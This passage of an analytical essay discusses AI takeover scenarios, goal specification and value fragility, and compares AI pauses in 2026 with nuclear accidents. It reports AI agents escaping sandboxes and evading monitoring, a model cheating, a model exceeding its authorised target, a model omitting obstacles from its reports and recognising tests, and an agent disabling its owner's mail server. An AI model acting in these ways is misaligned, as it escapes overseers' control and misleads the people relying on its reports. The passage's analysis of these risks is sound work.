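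Soares thinks that making an AI care about people a little, and keep caring as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He also doubts that slight concern would protect people as they are. Humans who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and change nature deeply in the process. An AI fond of something like humanity could likewise replace people with improved copies.

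An AI that cares about human lives may still take Earth's sunlight for other uses. Suppose it would give up at most a ten-billionth of the Sun's output to keep people alive. Earth receives more than four times that much, so the AI would not leave Earth its sunlight. But a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Even if growing their food took a hundred times as much energy, the AI could keep everyone alive in closed habitats with a small part of the energy it was willing to give up.

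| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | The same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to run eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| The light that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A gap at Mercury's distance that leaves the whole Sun visible | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |

Keeping humans alive therefore takes fewer resources than preserving their world as well, so an AI that cared just enough to keep them alive might still take away their sky, oceans and cities.

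### The industry that comes first

An AI would have to build or take over industry on Earth before it could use anything in space. Putting even a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury requires factories, rockets and fuel. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probes directly from Earth would take about three times as much energy as humanity now uses in a year, even with their efficient launcher, so an AI in a hurry would need to expand industry enormously.

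Christiano considers damage from rapid building on Earth a more plausible danger than the loss of sunlight. An AI that built as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect. He guesses that keeping Earth liveable would delay the AI by something like a month rather than a year. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun*, using an AI model for the arithmetic, estimates that a two-year delay would put 0.00000004 per cent of the universe permanently out of reach, because distant galaxies are moving away from us. At that rate, a one-month delay would put about one part in 60 billion out of reach. This rough estimate falls within Christiano's range.

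An AI with no rivals could easily accept such a delay. But if several AIs were fighting over the solar system, one that started a few days earlier might win a much larger share. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares expects less conflict because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

Companies already plan to put computers in space. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a proposal for solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips, and said it planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight and need no land.

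These plans support Schmidhuber's claim that space has plenty of energy, but they are not evidence that an AI would choose to go there. People made the plans to serve customers on Earth, and the satellites would depend on factories and launch sites on the ground. The plans might make an AI's later departure less damaging, because some of the industry it needed would already be in place.

### What would remain

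An AI that wanted to be somewhere else, and was patient, could leave Earth without changing it beyond recognition. It could board an ordinary rocket with a small factory, travel slowly to another star and start building there. People would lose whatever services it had provided, which might be a serious shock, but they would still have their planet and institutions, and could build another AI.

Schmidhuber's argument gives no reason to expect an AI that goes into space and leaves Earth alone. His AIs go into space for resources, which also gives them a reason to use Earth and the Sun. An AI that left both alone must want little, care about what lives here, or find using them more trouble than it is worth. Distance alone would protect Earth only if the AI never returned for more resources.

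The protection would also have to last. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that advanced AI will use up most of the Sun within 10,000 years, because the Sun contains nearly all the nearby matter that could be made into computers. A commenter doubts the timetable, since pulling the Sun apart would take roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years. Even on a much slower schedule, an AI that began by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would later have to replace that light.

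An AI could also go far away and still control what people do. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation worried about rivals might station "police probes" throughout the universe that could stay hidden and act only to prevent unauthorised changes. If an AI left such probes around Earth, people could farm, trade and hold elections much as they do now, and might discover the probes only when they tried and failed to build a second superintelligence.

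## Building an AI that aims at the world, and at the right world

The paperclip maximiser, the AI with the fortress and the AI that leaves Earth are all imagined as already having goals. Real developers would have to give an AI its goal, and people who think this requires great care offer two different reasons. One is that a carelessly built AI would never pursue anything in the outside world, so the hoped-for transformation would not happen. The other is that it would transform the world into something nobody wants.

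The two arguments predict opposite failures, although they are easy to confuse. An idle AI would disappoint developers who feared only that nothing would happen, but it would relieve those who feared a bad transformation.

### Goals about things an AI never sees

A cleaning robot sees only its camera's picture, so a programmer who wants its goal to be about the floor has to write that goal in terms of the robot's model of the room, which changes as the robot learns.

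De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines the resulting problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. In an ontological crisis, the agent adopts a better ontology in which its old goal has no clear meaning.

Suppose an agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. The agent now understands the world better but no longer knows what its goal refers to. Human physicists adapted to this change because they could ask what the idea of temperature had been for, while the agent has only its old formula.

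De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

A program looks for two translations, one in each direction, that allow either model to do the other's work. The agent should be able to translate its position into the old model, work out there what a step to the right would do, and translate the answer back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly, and both models should predict the same sights. The program adjusts the translations until the total mismatch is as small as it can make it. The old goal then gives each new place a score:

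U_new(x) = Σ φ(y|x)·U_old(y)

Here x is a place in the new model, y is a place in the old one, and φ(y|x) is the probability that the translation matches x with y. The table uses the best translation from ten runs. Its last column applies that translation to a goal de Blanc did not try.

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the second place from the left |
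|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as intended. But that goal is easy to translate, because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If its goal was the second place from the left, the translation counts the middle of the corridor as half a success, which nobody intended. Larger changes to the agent's model of the world would be even harder to handle. An AI whose goal was to protect people might come to model them as patterns of information, and would then have to decide whether deleting one of two identical copies was a death. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

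*Natural Latents* (2025) describes conditions under which a quantity is guaranteed to survive a change of theory. It considers an old theory that correctly predicts two parts of the world, such as the two halves of a tank of gas. A quantity will carry over to a new theory of how the parts interact if it can be worked out from either part alone and if, once it is known, neither part gives any more information about the other. Temperature comes close, since a thermometer in either half can measure it. It is far from obvious that human welfare or freedom meets these conditions.

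Developers could avoid ontological crises by defining the agent's goal entirely in terms of its inputs, because its input channels, such as a camera, stay the same when its beliefs change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because it invites wireheading.

Some commenters in online debates about AI risk conclude that goals about the outside world are far harder to build than goals about things inside a program. A program can easily search for the settings that make a simulated microchip fastest, because everything the goal refers to is inside the program. To aim at producing a faster physical chip, it would need a definition that identified real chips. To protect itself, it would have to work out that the electrons in a particular machine were running its own mind. These commenters add that useful AI needs neither ability, so people would have to build a dangerous goal on purpose and with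 great effort.

This is plausible for goals written as a formula, but less so for goals a system acquires through training. Nobody gave humans a formal definition of a child, yet most parents care about their children and not only about the sight of them.

Recent AI agents also affect things outside themselves without a formal definition of them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that was keeping a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, but it disabled its own mail server instead, failing to realise that its owner would lose access too. We can't tell whether the agent had any lasting goal about the world, but it could do damage without one.

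### Trying again until something works

Suppose the commenters are right, and most AIs turn inward and do nothing. Their developers would discard these failed products and build others.

Suppose each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of turning inward, independently of the others. The chance that twenty attempts all turn inward is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one does not is about 88 per cent. Seven attempts are enough for a better than even chance. Even if each attempt had a 99 per cent chance of turning inward, the chance that at least one of two hundred did not would be about 87 per cent.

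The attempts would probably not be independent, because laboratories copy one another's methods, including any flaws. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the standard method always produces an inward AI, and that otherwise each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of producing one. A single attempt still has a 90 per cent chance of turning inward. But twenty attempts now give only a 49 per cent chance of at least one outward AI, and more attempts with that method cannot raise the chance above 50 per cent. Developers could change the method after enough failures, which would help if they understood what had gone wrong.

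Discarding idle systems also selects for useful behaviour, but a system can behave usefully without having a goal about the outside world. Developers would keep a robot that swept the floor just to improve its camera reading, and they might not discover its real goal until they had given it more freedom.

The argument also depends on every failure being harmless. An AI that turned inward but planned far ahead might seize power to protect its reward, and a serious accident might lead the public to demand an end to the attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing an outward AI, an 88 per cent chance of failing harmlessly and a 2 per cent chance of ending all further attempts. The chance of an outward AI within twenty attempts is then 77 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if every failure were harmless.

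The difficulty of giving an AI goals about the outside world is more likely to delay a transformation than to prevent it, because many laboratories are trying and only one has to succeed.

### One missing value

The paperclip maximiser has a goal about the outside world and is a disaster. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that even a goal very close to ours could make the future almost worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't object to repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind cares about pleasant feelings but not about whether what they represent is real, so it feels as if it has helped a friend without ever helping anyone. An AI might also make real discoveries without being conscious, and then nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

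The reference page *Complexity of value* separates two claims. Values are complex if no short set of rules can sum them up. They are fragile if losing even a small part of the rules could lead to results most of us would find unacceptable. The page compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. But something can be complex without being fragile. Most readers could still enjoy a long novel with a page missing.

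Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to restore the missing value, just as the paperclip maximiser would have no reason to change its goal. It also wouldn't need human boredom to be effective. Suppose it has tried a million experiences and the best scores 0.99 out of a possible 1. Further searching can improve on that by at most 0.01, so once the downside of searching outweighs that gain, it will repeat the best experience for ever.

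*In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, suggests the target is somewhat larger, because a future could be worthwhile without preserving human values in every detail. He picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these.

The economist Robin Hanson had read all the essays behind the argument and still disagreed. In the comments on LessWrong's *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. He accepts that he is judging the future by human standards too, but points out that the wish for a strange and varied future is itself a human value.

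Another commenter on *What is human morals and metamorals?* compares human values to the scoring function of the chess computer Deep Blue, which had 8,000 parts. Someone who lost all of them but knew that the aim was to win could still build a strong player. Perhaps a clever machine could likewise recover human values from some simpler aim. But, as another participant answers, people care about the individual values themselves. The simpler aim behind them is presumably reproduction, and few people would be happy with a universe that contained many copies of human genes and nothing else they cared about.

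A third objection is that only an AI with an overwhelming advantage over everyone else could optimise one faulty goal without restraint. Several competing AIs might produce a more complicated and less dull world. This objection weakens the prediction of endless repetition, but a complicated world can still be terrible for the people in it.

### Models that learned from people

Yudkowsky wrote the essay long before today's language models existed. These models learn from huge amounts of human text, and they pick up a great deal about what people like, fear and forbid without anyone having to specify it. Katja Grace compares values to faces, which are fragile in much the same sense because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But image generators that learn from photographs don't leave out noses, because a machine that learns from examples can get many details right at once.

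Soares replies that we should ask for the most face-like image possible and see whether it still looks human. A system's idea of a face might work for ordinary pictures but fail when a program searches for the most extreme example. Others in the debate answer that modern face generators don't have this problem.

Such errors can be very hard to find by ordinary testing. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses a network that had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The rule was simple, since the spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3. The network was nearly always right, but it still misclassified some points. A program that searches for mistakes can find errors that random tests would almost always miss.

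A superintelligence that looked for the highest-scoring future would be doing a search of this kind, even if it wasn't trying to find mistakes. Suppose a learned score ranks a million plans correctly, except that it puts one worthless plan at the top. An AI that always chooses the top plan will choose the worthless one, while an AI that chooses at random from the top-rated 1 per cent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Values learned from text are therefore safer in an AI that settles for a good plan than in one that maximises the score.

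The behaviour of recent systems supports both sides. Language models often give sensible answers to a wide range of everyday requests, which would be surprising if a machine had to learn all of human values before any of them were useful. But the agent in *Agents of Chaos* recognised the values of secrecy and obedience to its owner and handled the conflict between them badly. The paper raises but does not answer the question of who is responsible when such values conflict. The cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol raises a different concern, that a model can know a strategy is forbidden and use it anyway.

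Even a well-behaved AI may not share our values. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes acting in line with human values from having them. The difference would matter most once people could no longer correct the AI. The paper also discusses AIs that could reason morally for themselves, but it describes building them as not very realistic at present and adds that nothing would guarantee their values matched ours.

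### How narrow the target is

Even if developers give an AI a goal that people broadly approve of, the future could still fall far short of what was possible, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) in *No Easy Eutopia*. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means better than all but about one in 10,000 of the ways things could go. A mostly great future scores at least 0.5, and a eutopia, or near-best future, scores at least 0.9. If a future scores less than 0.5, an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

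They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war has ended and nature has recovered. Many people would expect this to score close to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill list serious moral mistakes that such a society could still be making, perhaps without anyone noticing:

- It might treat conscious digital minds as property.
- It might be far too small, if a larger number of happy lives would be better.
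- It might let whoever got there first claim the resources of space.
- It might have the wrong idea of a good life. If only conscious experience matters, a society devoted to friendship and learning wastes resources that could have produced bliss. If friendship and learning matter in themselves, a society devoted to bliss loses almost everything.

To show how one mistake could ruin the total, they use a model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on every one has a value of 0.59. If one factor drops to 0.05, the value falls to 0.03, which is about the average for all futures in the model. About one future in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more, and only about 1.5 per cent are worth at least half that.

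The low average depends on the model's assumptions. If society got all five factors right or wrong together, because the same wisdom helped with each, the average value would be about 0.17. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one that spread wild animal suffering across the universe. It adds that with hundreds of factors the average would become absurdly small. Since nobody knows how many factors there are or how they combine, the model best serves to illustrate how a single flaw could matter.

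The more general argument is about how value grows with resources. On some moral views, twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. On other views, value levels off, and a single star system might be enough for a mostly great future. But if good and bad things level off separately, one star system's worth of suffering, spread thinly across all those galaxies, could cancel more than half of the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a few views on which a mostly great future is easy to reach, and think those views have serious problems.

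However, they use a much higher standard than most people would. In April 2026, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren or neutral, because its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. One can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect a transformation that nearly everyone would welcome. Yudkowsky's argument is more threatening, because endlessly repeating one experience would be a failure even by ordinary standards.

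A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill's companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. People might likewise aim for a very good future, with help from AI advisers. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree on one. Most people have done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move apart as they do more, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

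People who disagree could still trade. If some want bliss and others want wisdom, they could agree to create beings with both. But they could also threaten one another, and carrying out a few of those threats could destroy much of the future's value. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. His summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, concludes that a near-best future is very unlikely unless people try really hard to bring it about.

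A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asks why we shouldn't concentrate on steady improvements if even determined effort would probably fail to reach a near-best future. MacAskill's advice is fairly similar. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he would aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future, instead of choosing that future now. An AI built for this purpose would need to keep options open and let people correct it, which may be easier than giving it a complete and correct account of what is good.

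### Both chances together

A transformation that people want requires an AI that acts on the world and has good aims, so its probability is:

P(wanted) = P(outward) × P(good aims, given outward)

"Outward" here describes what the AI does on a large scale, so it includes a wireheaded AI that takes the Earth's energy to protect its reward, even though that AI's goal is inward. The percentages below are illustrative.

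| AI acts outward | Aims are good, if it acts outward | Wanted transformation | Unwanted transformation | No transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 88 | 10 | 9 | 79 | 12 |
| 88 | 50 | 44 | 44 | 12 |

Suppose engineers learn to build outward goals more reliably but learn nothing about choosing good aims. If the chance of an AI that acts outward rises from 50 to 88 per cent, the chance of a wanted transformation rises by only 4 percentage points, while the chance of an unwanted one rises by 34. Solving the problem of ontological crises could therefore make the world more dangerous if the solution worked equally well for the goal of making paperclips and the goal of promoting human welfare. A solution would do more good if it showed how to keep a goal tied to what people care about. De Blanc recommends studying how humans reinterpret their own values when their picture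 of the world changes, which might help with both problems.

Repeated attempts make developers more likely to build an AI that aims at the world, but they add much less to the chance that its aims are good. Developers can discard an idle system and start again. They may not get another attempt if a superintelligence has bad aims and enough power to resist its developers, so they would have to test its aims before giving it that power.

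## Accidents that halt a technology: nuclear power and the AI pauses of 2026

Even developers who don't expect to build AI that could seize power have a reason to be careful. If an AI system caused an accident that killed hundreds of people, governments might halt AI development long before it changed the world. In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AI with nuclear power, where accidents held back the industry and so deprived people of many of its benefits.

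The comparison assumes that accidents really were what held nuclear power back, and researchers disagree about how far that is true.

### Reactor orders before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities then cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders, according to the think tank Brookings (2016). Just before the accident, 53 per cent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants and 29 per cent did not, according to a poll cited in The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985*. Afterwards, opponents were in the majority for the first time.

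But orders had nearly stopped before the accident. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. They ordered none in 1979. The Wilson Quarterly counts 40 cancellations in the four years before the accident and 61 in the years after it.

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) attribute most of this to weak demand and rising costs. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 per cent. A utility that started a ten-year project expecting demand to double would have seen it rise by only about a third. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they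 had 35 per cent more.

High interest rates also made plants more expensive. Rates reached about 20 per cent around the time of the accident, and a plant earns nothing until it is finished. Builders had sometimes started work with only a tenth of the design complete, so they had to make costly changes later. Koomey and Hultman add that reactor costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, though none of these countries had a comparable accident.

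They accept that Three Mile Island damaged trust in the industry and led to stricter rules, which delayed plants already under construction, but they think the other causes mattered more in total. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, report that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. An accident in 1979 can't explain why orders collapsed between 1973 and 1978. It could help explain why orders didn't recover when interest rates fell, and figures from before the accident are of little use in judging that.

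### What Chernobyl changed

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and released radioactive material for about nine days. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure how much the accident slowed the industry. For the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, they compared how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after the accident.

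| Countries | Simple comparison | Allowing for income per person | Allowing for each country's own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

Each number is the change in the yearly growth of a country's reactor fleet. A figure of −1.01 means that each country's fleet grew by about one fewer reactor a year. The fall was much larger in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985.

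Makarin and colleagues think the coal, oil and gas industries exploited public fear. They compared fossil-fuel companies' donations with votes in the American Congress between 1979 and 2014. Larger donations were associated with fewer votes for nuclear power only after Chernobyl, and the change was concentrated in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions also became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other safety issues. An accident may therefore do the most damage to a technology that already has well-organised opponents.

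The study doesn't fully separate Chernobyl's effect from that of earlier events. Every country heard about the accident, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Makarin and colleagues also count reactors when they start operating, years after utilities order them. Time magazine put the average construction period at twelve years by the end of the 1970s. At that pace, a reactor ordered in 1973 would have opened in about 1985, so the American fleet would have stopped growing around the time of Chernobyl even without the accident. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. If fear of another accident caused those delays, the lack of new orders explains only part of the slowdown.

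Chernobyl's effect is much clearer in some places. Ukraine's parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1990, after protests that drew tens of thousands of people, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes. In Finland, favourable opinions of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 per cent after the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* argues that the accident damaged the technology's prospects but was not the only reason for its decline, which seems about right.

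Nuclear power declined but did not halt worldwide. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, dates the fall in new construction to 1975, but nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked in 1996, at 17 per cent, and has since dropped to about 10 per cent. China has built 58 working reactors and approved about ten more a year between 2022 and 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*. Interest is returning elsewhere too, according to *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026).

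Accidents therefore seem able to hold back a technology for decades in some countries, at least when it is already expensive and demand is weak. AI companies in 2026 are in a much better position than the reactor builders of 1979, because their revenue is growing very fast and investors are eager to invest more. But they may be more vulnerable in one respect, because a handful of companies make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that people came to associate the nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and a system that left decisions to too few people.

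### What the AI companies stopped

AI has had no accident comparable to Chernobyl. The closest it came to a serious accident in 2026 was probably the July attack on Hugging Face, after which OpenAI stopped some of its own work. A second incident followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What happened next |
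|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted the run |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Work resumed without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

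None of these was a complete stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the summer pause. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the cost and delay to its research as "great". OpenAI also began rewriting its main set of safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

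Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry similarly set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to oversee every American plant. According to Brookings, it did so because it feared that one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry.

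OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting software flaws and configuration errors unknown to OpenAI. OpenAI says it fixed these. In a separate review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

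### A delayed release and some lasting costs

The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra to customers 16 days after it announced the first pause. By then, Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating led to stronger safeguards but did not prevent the release.

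GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a safety failure can delay deployment. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held the model back because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what kind of work it had done. Only weeks earlier, the company had reported success on a closely related problem with the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model never went beyond its authorised target in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards.

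The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived less than two months later. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI states in its safety report that the model more often leaves out obstacles it met when it describes its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In early tests it was easier to persuade to break its rules than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the model would refuse. The company released it despite these problems, and it is the first public OpenAI model to reach the company's High level for helping to improve AI.

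So far, safety failures have briefly interrupted AI development and delayed one product. Some of the effects have outlasted the pauses. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. GPT-6.2's stricter limits also make it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. The Three Mile Island accident likewise affected American plants partly through stricter rules that raised the cost of building. But AI companies can pay for a good deal of extra computing while demand is growing, and as of November there was no evidence that these burdens would stop them.

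The pauses are a poor guide to what would happen after an accident that killed many people. The companies themselves chose when to stop and when to start again. After such an accident, a legislature facing angry voters might decide instead, as Ukraine's did.

### How long a halt would have to last

Whether fear of a halt justifies slower work depends a good deal on how long the halt would last. Suppose a transformation is ten years away, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance of an accident that stops the work for forty years. The chance of at least one such accident in that time is about 40 per cent, so the expected delay is about 16 years, counting at most one halt.

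Now suppose precautions cut the yearly chance of an accident to 1 per cent but add three years to the work. The chance of an accident over the thirteen years is about 12 per cent. Accidents add an expected 4.9 years and the precautions add three, for an expected delay of about eight years. Someone who cared only about how soon the transformation came would choose the precautions.

If an accident stopped the work for only a month, precautions that added three years would slow the project overall, because the expected delay without them would be about 12 days. The pauses of 2026 are closer to this second case, while nuclear power in some Western countries is closer to the first. An AI company that has always restarted within weeks may therefore conclude that accidents cause little delay, and it will be badly wrong if the next one leads to a ban.

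Competition weakens the argument further. The calculation treats the developers as one group, but a company that takes fewer precautions gains a lead for itself, while an accident could halt everyone. China's reactors also show that a halt in one country need not stop a technology elsewhere, so an accident might affect who brings about a transformation more than whether it happens.

### The cost of delay

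Too much precaution can prevent a transformation, just as an accident can, and the delay can also harm people. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more fossil fuel, which polluted the air. They warn readers not to take the figure literally. They assume that Chernobyl caused the whole slowdown they measured, and they leave out the accidents that additional reactors might have had. They also find that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that older reactors are more likely to have accidents. Caution about new reactors may therefore have made the existing fleet more dangerous.

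By their account, an American nuclear plant needs six to seven years for approval before construction, while China has recently built whole plants in four to six. Koomey and Hultman reply that some of the stricter American rules were justified because the accident had shown a real danger. The price of a reactor built without necessary safety equipment understates its true cost.

Delaying advanced AI could do far more harm than delaying reactors did if AI would cure common diseases. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that delaying technology matters because energy that could support enormous numbers of good lives goes to waste until people settle other galaxies. He nevertheless concludes that a delay of more than ten million years would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one percentage point.

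If a good future could last a billion years, starting it ten million years late would lose 1 per cent of it. An extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose the same amount on average. Galaxies last for billions of years, so an even longer delay would be acceptable to avoid that extra risk.

The result depends on the moral assumption that people who might exist in the distant future count as much as people alive now, and that it is a loss if they never exist. If only the present population of about eight billion counts, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 13 years. If AI could prevent every death, the same reduction would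 justify a delay of only about 16 months.

Bostrom accepts that people who care only about those already alive have much more reason to hurry. Even they would have a strong reason to wait a few years if AI posed a risk of several percentage points and waiting removed most of it. But waiting helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. Otherwise they face the same risk later, along with any wars or epidemics in the meantime. OpenAI did spend part of its 11-day pause in September finding and repairing flaws.

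The American government has so far put more weight on speed. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not put the brakes on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had said that pacing development would make sense, but without a rule that binds every company, one that slows down risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

### Aguirre's case for tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) also compares AI with nuclear technology, but he points to the limits that governments deliberately placed on it. He wants governments to set such rules for AI before an accident forces them to.

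Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the best humans. He would allow systems that lack one of the three. For example, a program could be brilliant at designing drugs and nothing else, or help with almost any task while a person supervised it. He calls these systems "Tool AI" and expects them to bring great advances in medicine, science and education. He would keep developers from combining all three properties until people knew how to do so safely and humanity as a whole had decided to go ahead.

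His reasons go beyond the fear that an AI might have bad aims. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that even a perfectly obedient AGI would be dangerous, because rival countries would see it as a threat to their survival and might attack to stop it. People would also hand over more and more decisions to it. A chief executive whose competitors followed the advice of much faster machines could hardly ignore similar advice, even without understanding it.

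To enforce the limits, Aguirre proposes making developers who combine the three properties liable for any harm, even if they were not careless. He also proposes a legal cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model. He thinks inspectors could enforce the cap because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computing power, so the cap would have to keep falling, and it would cover more ordinary computers as it fell.

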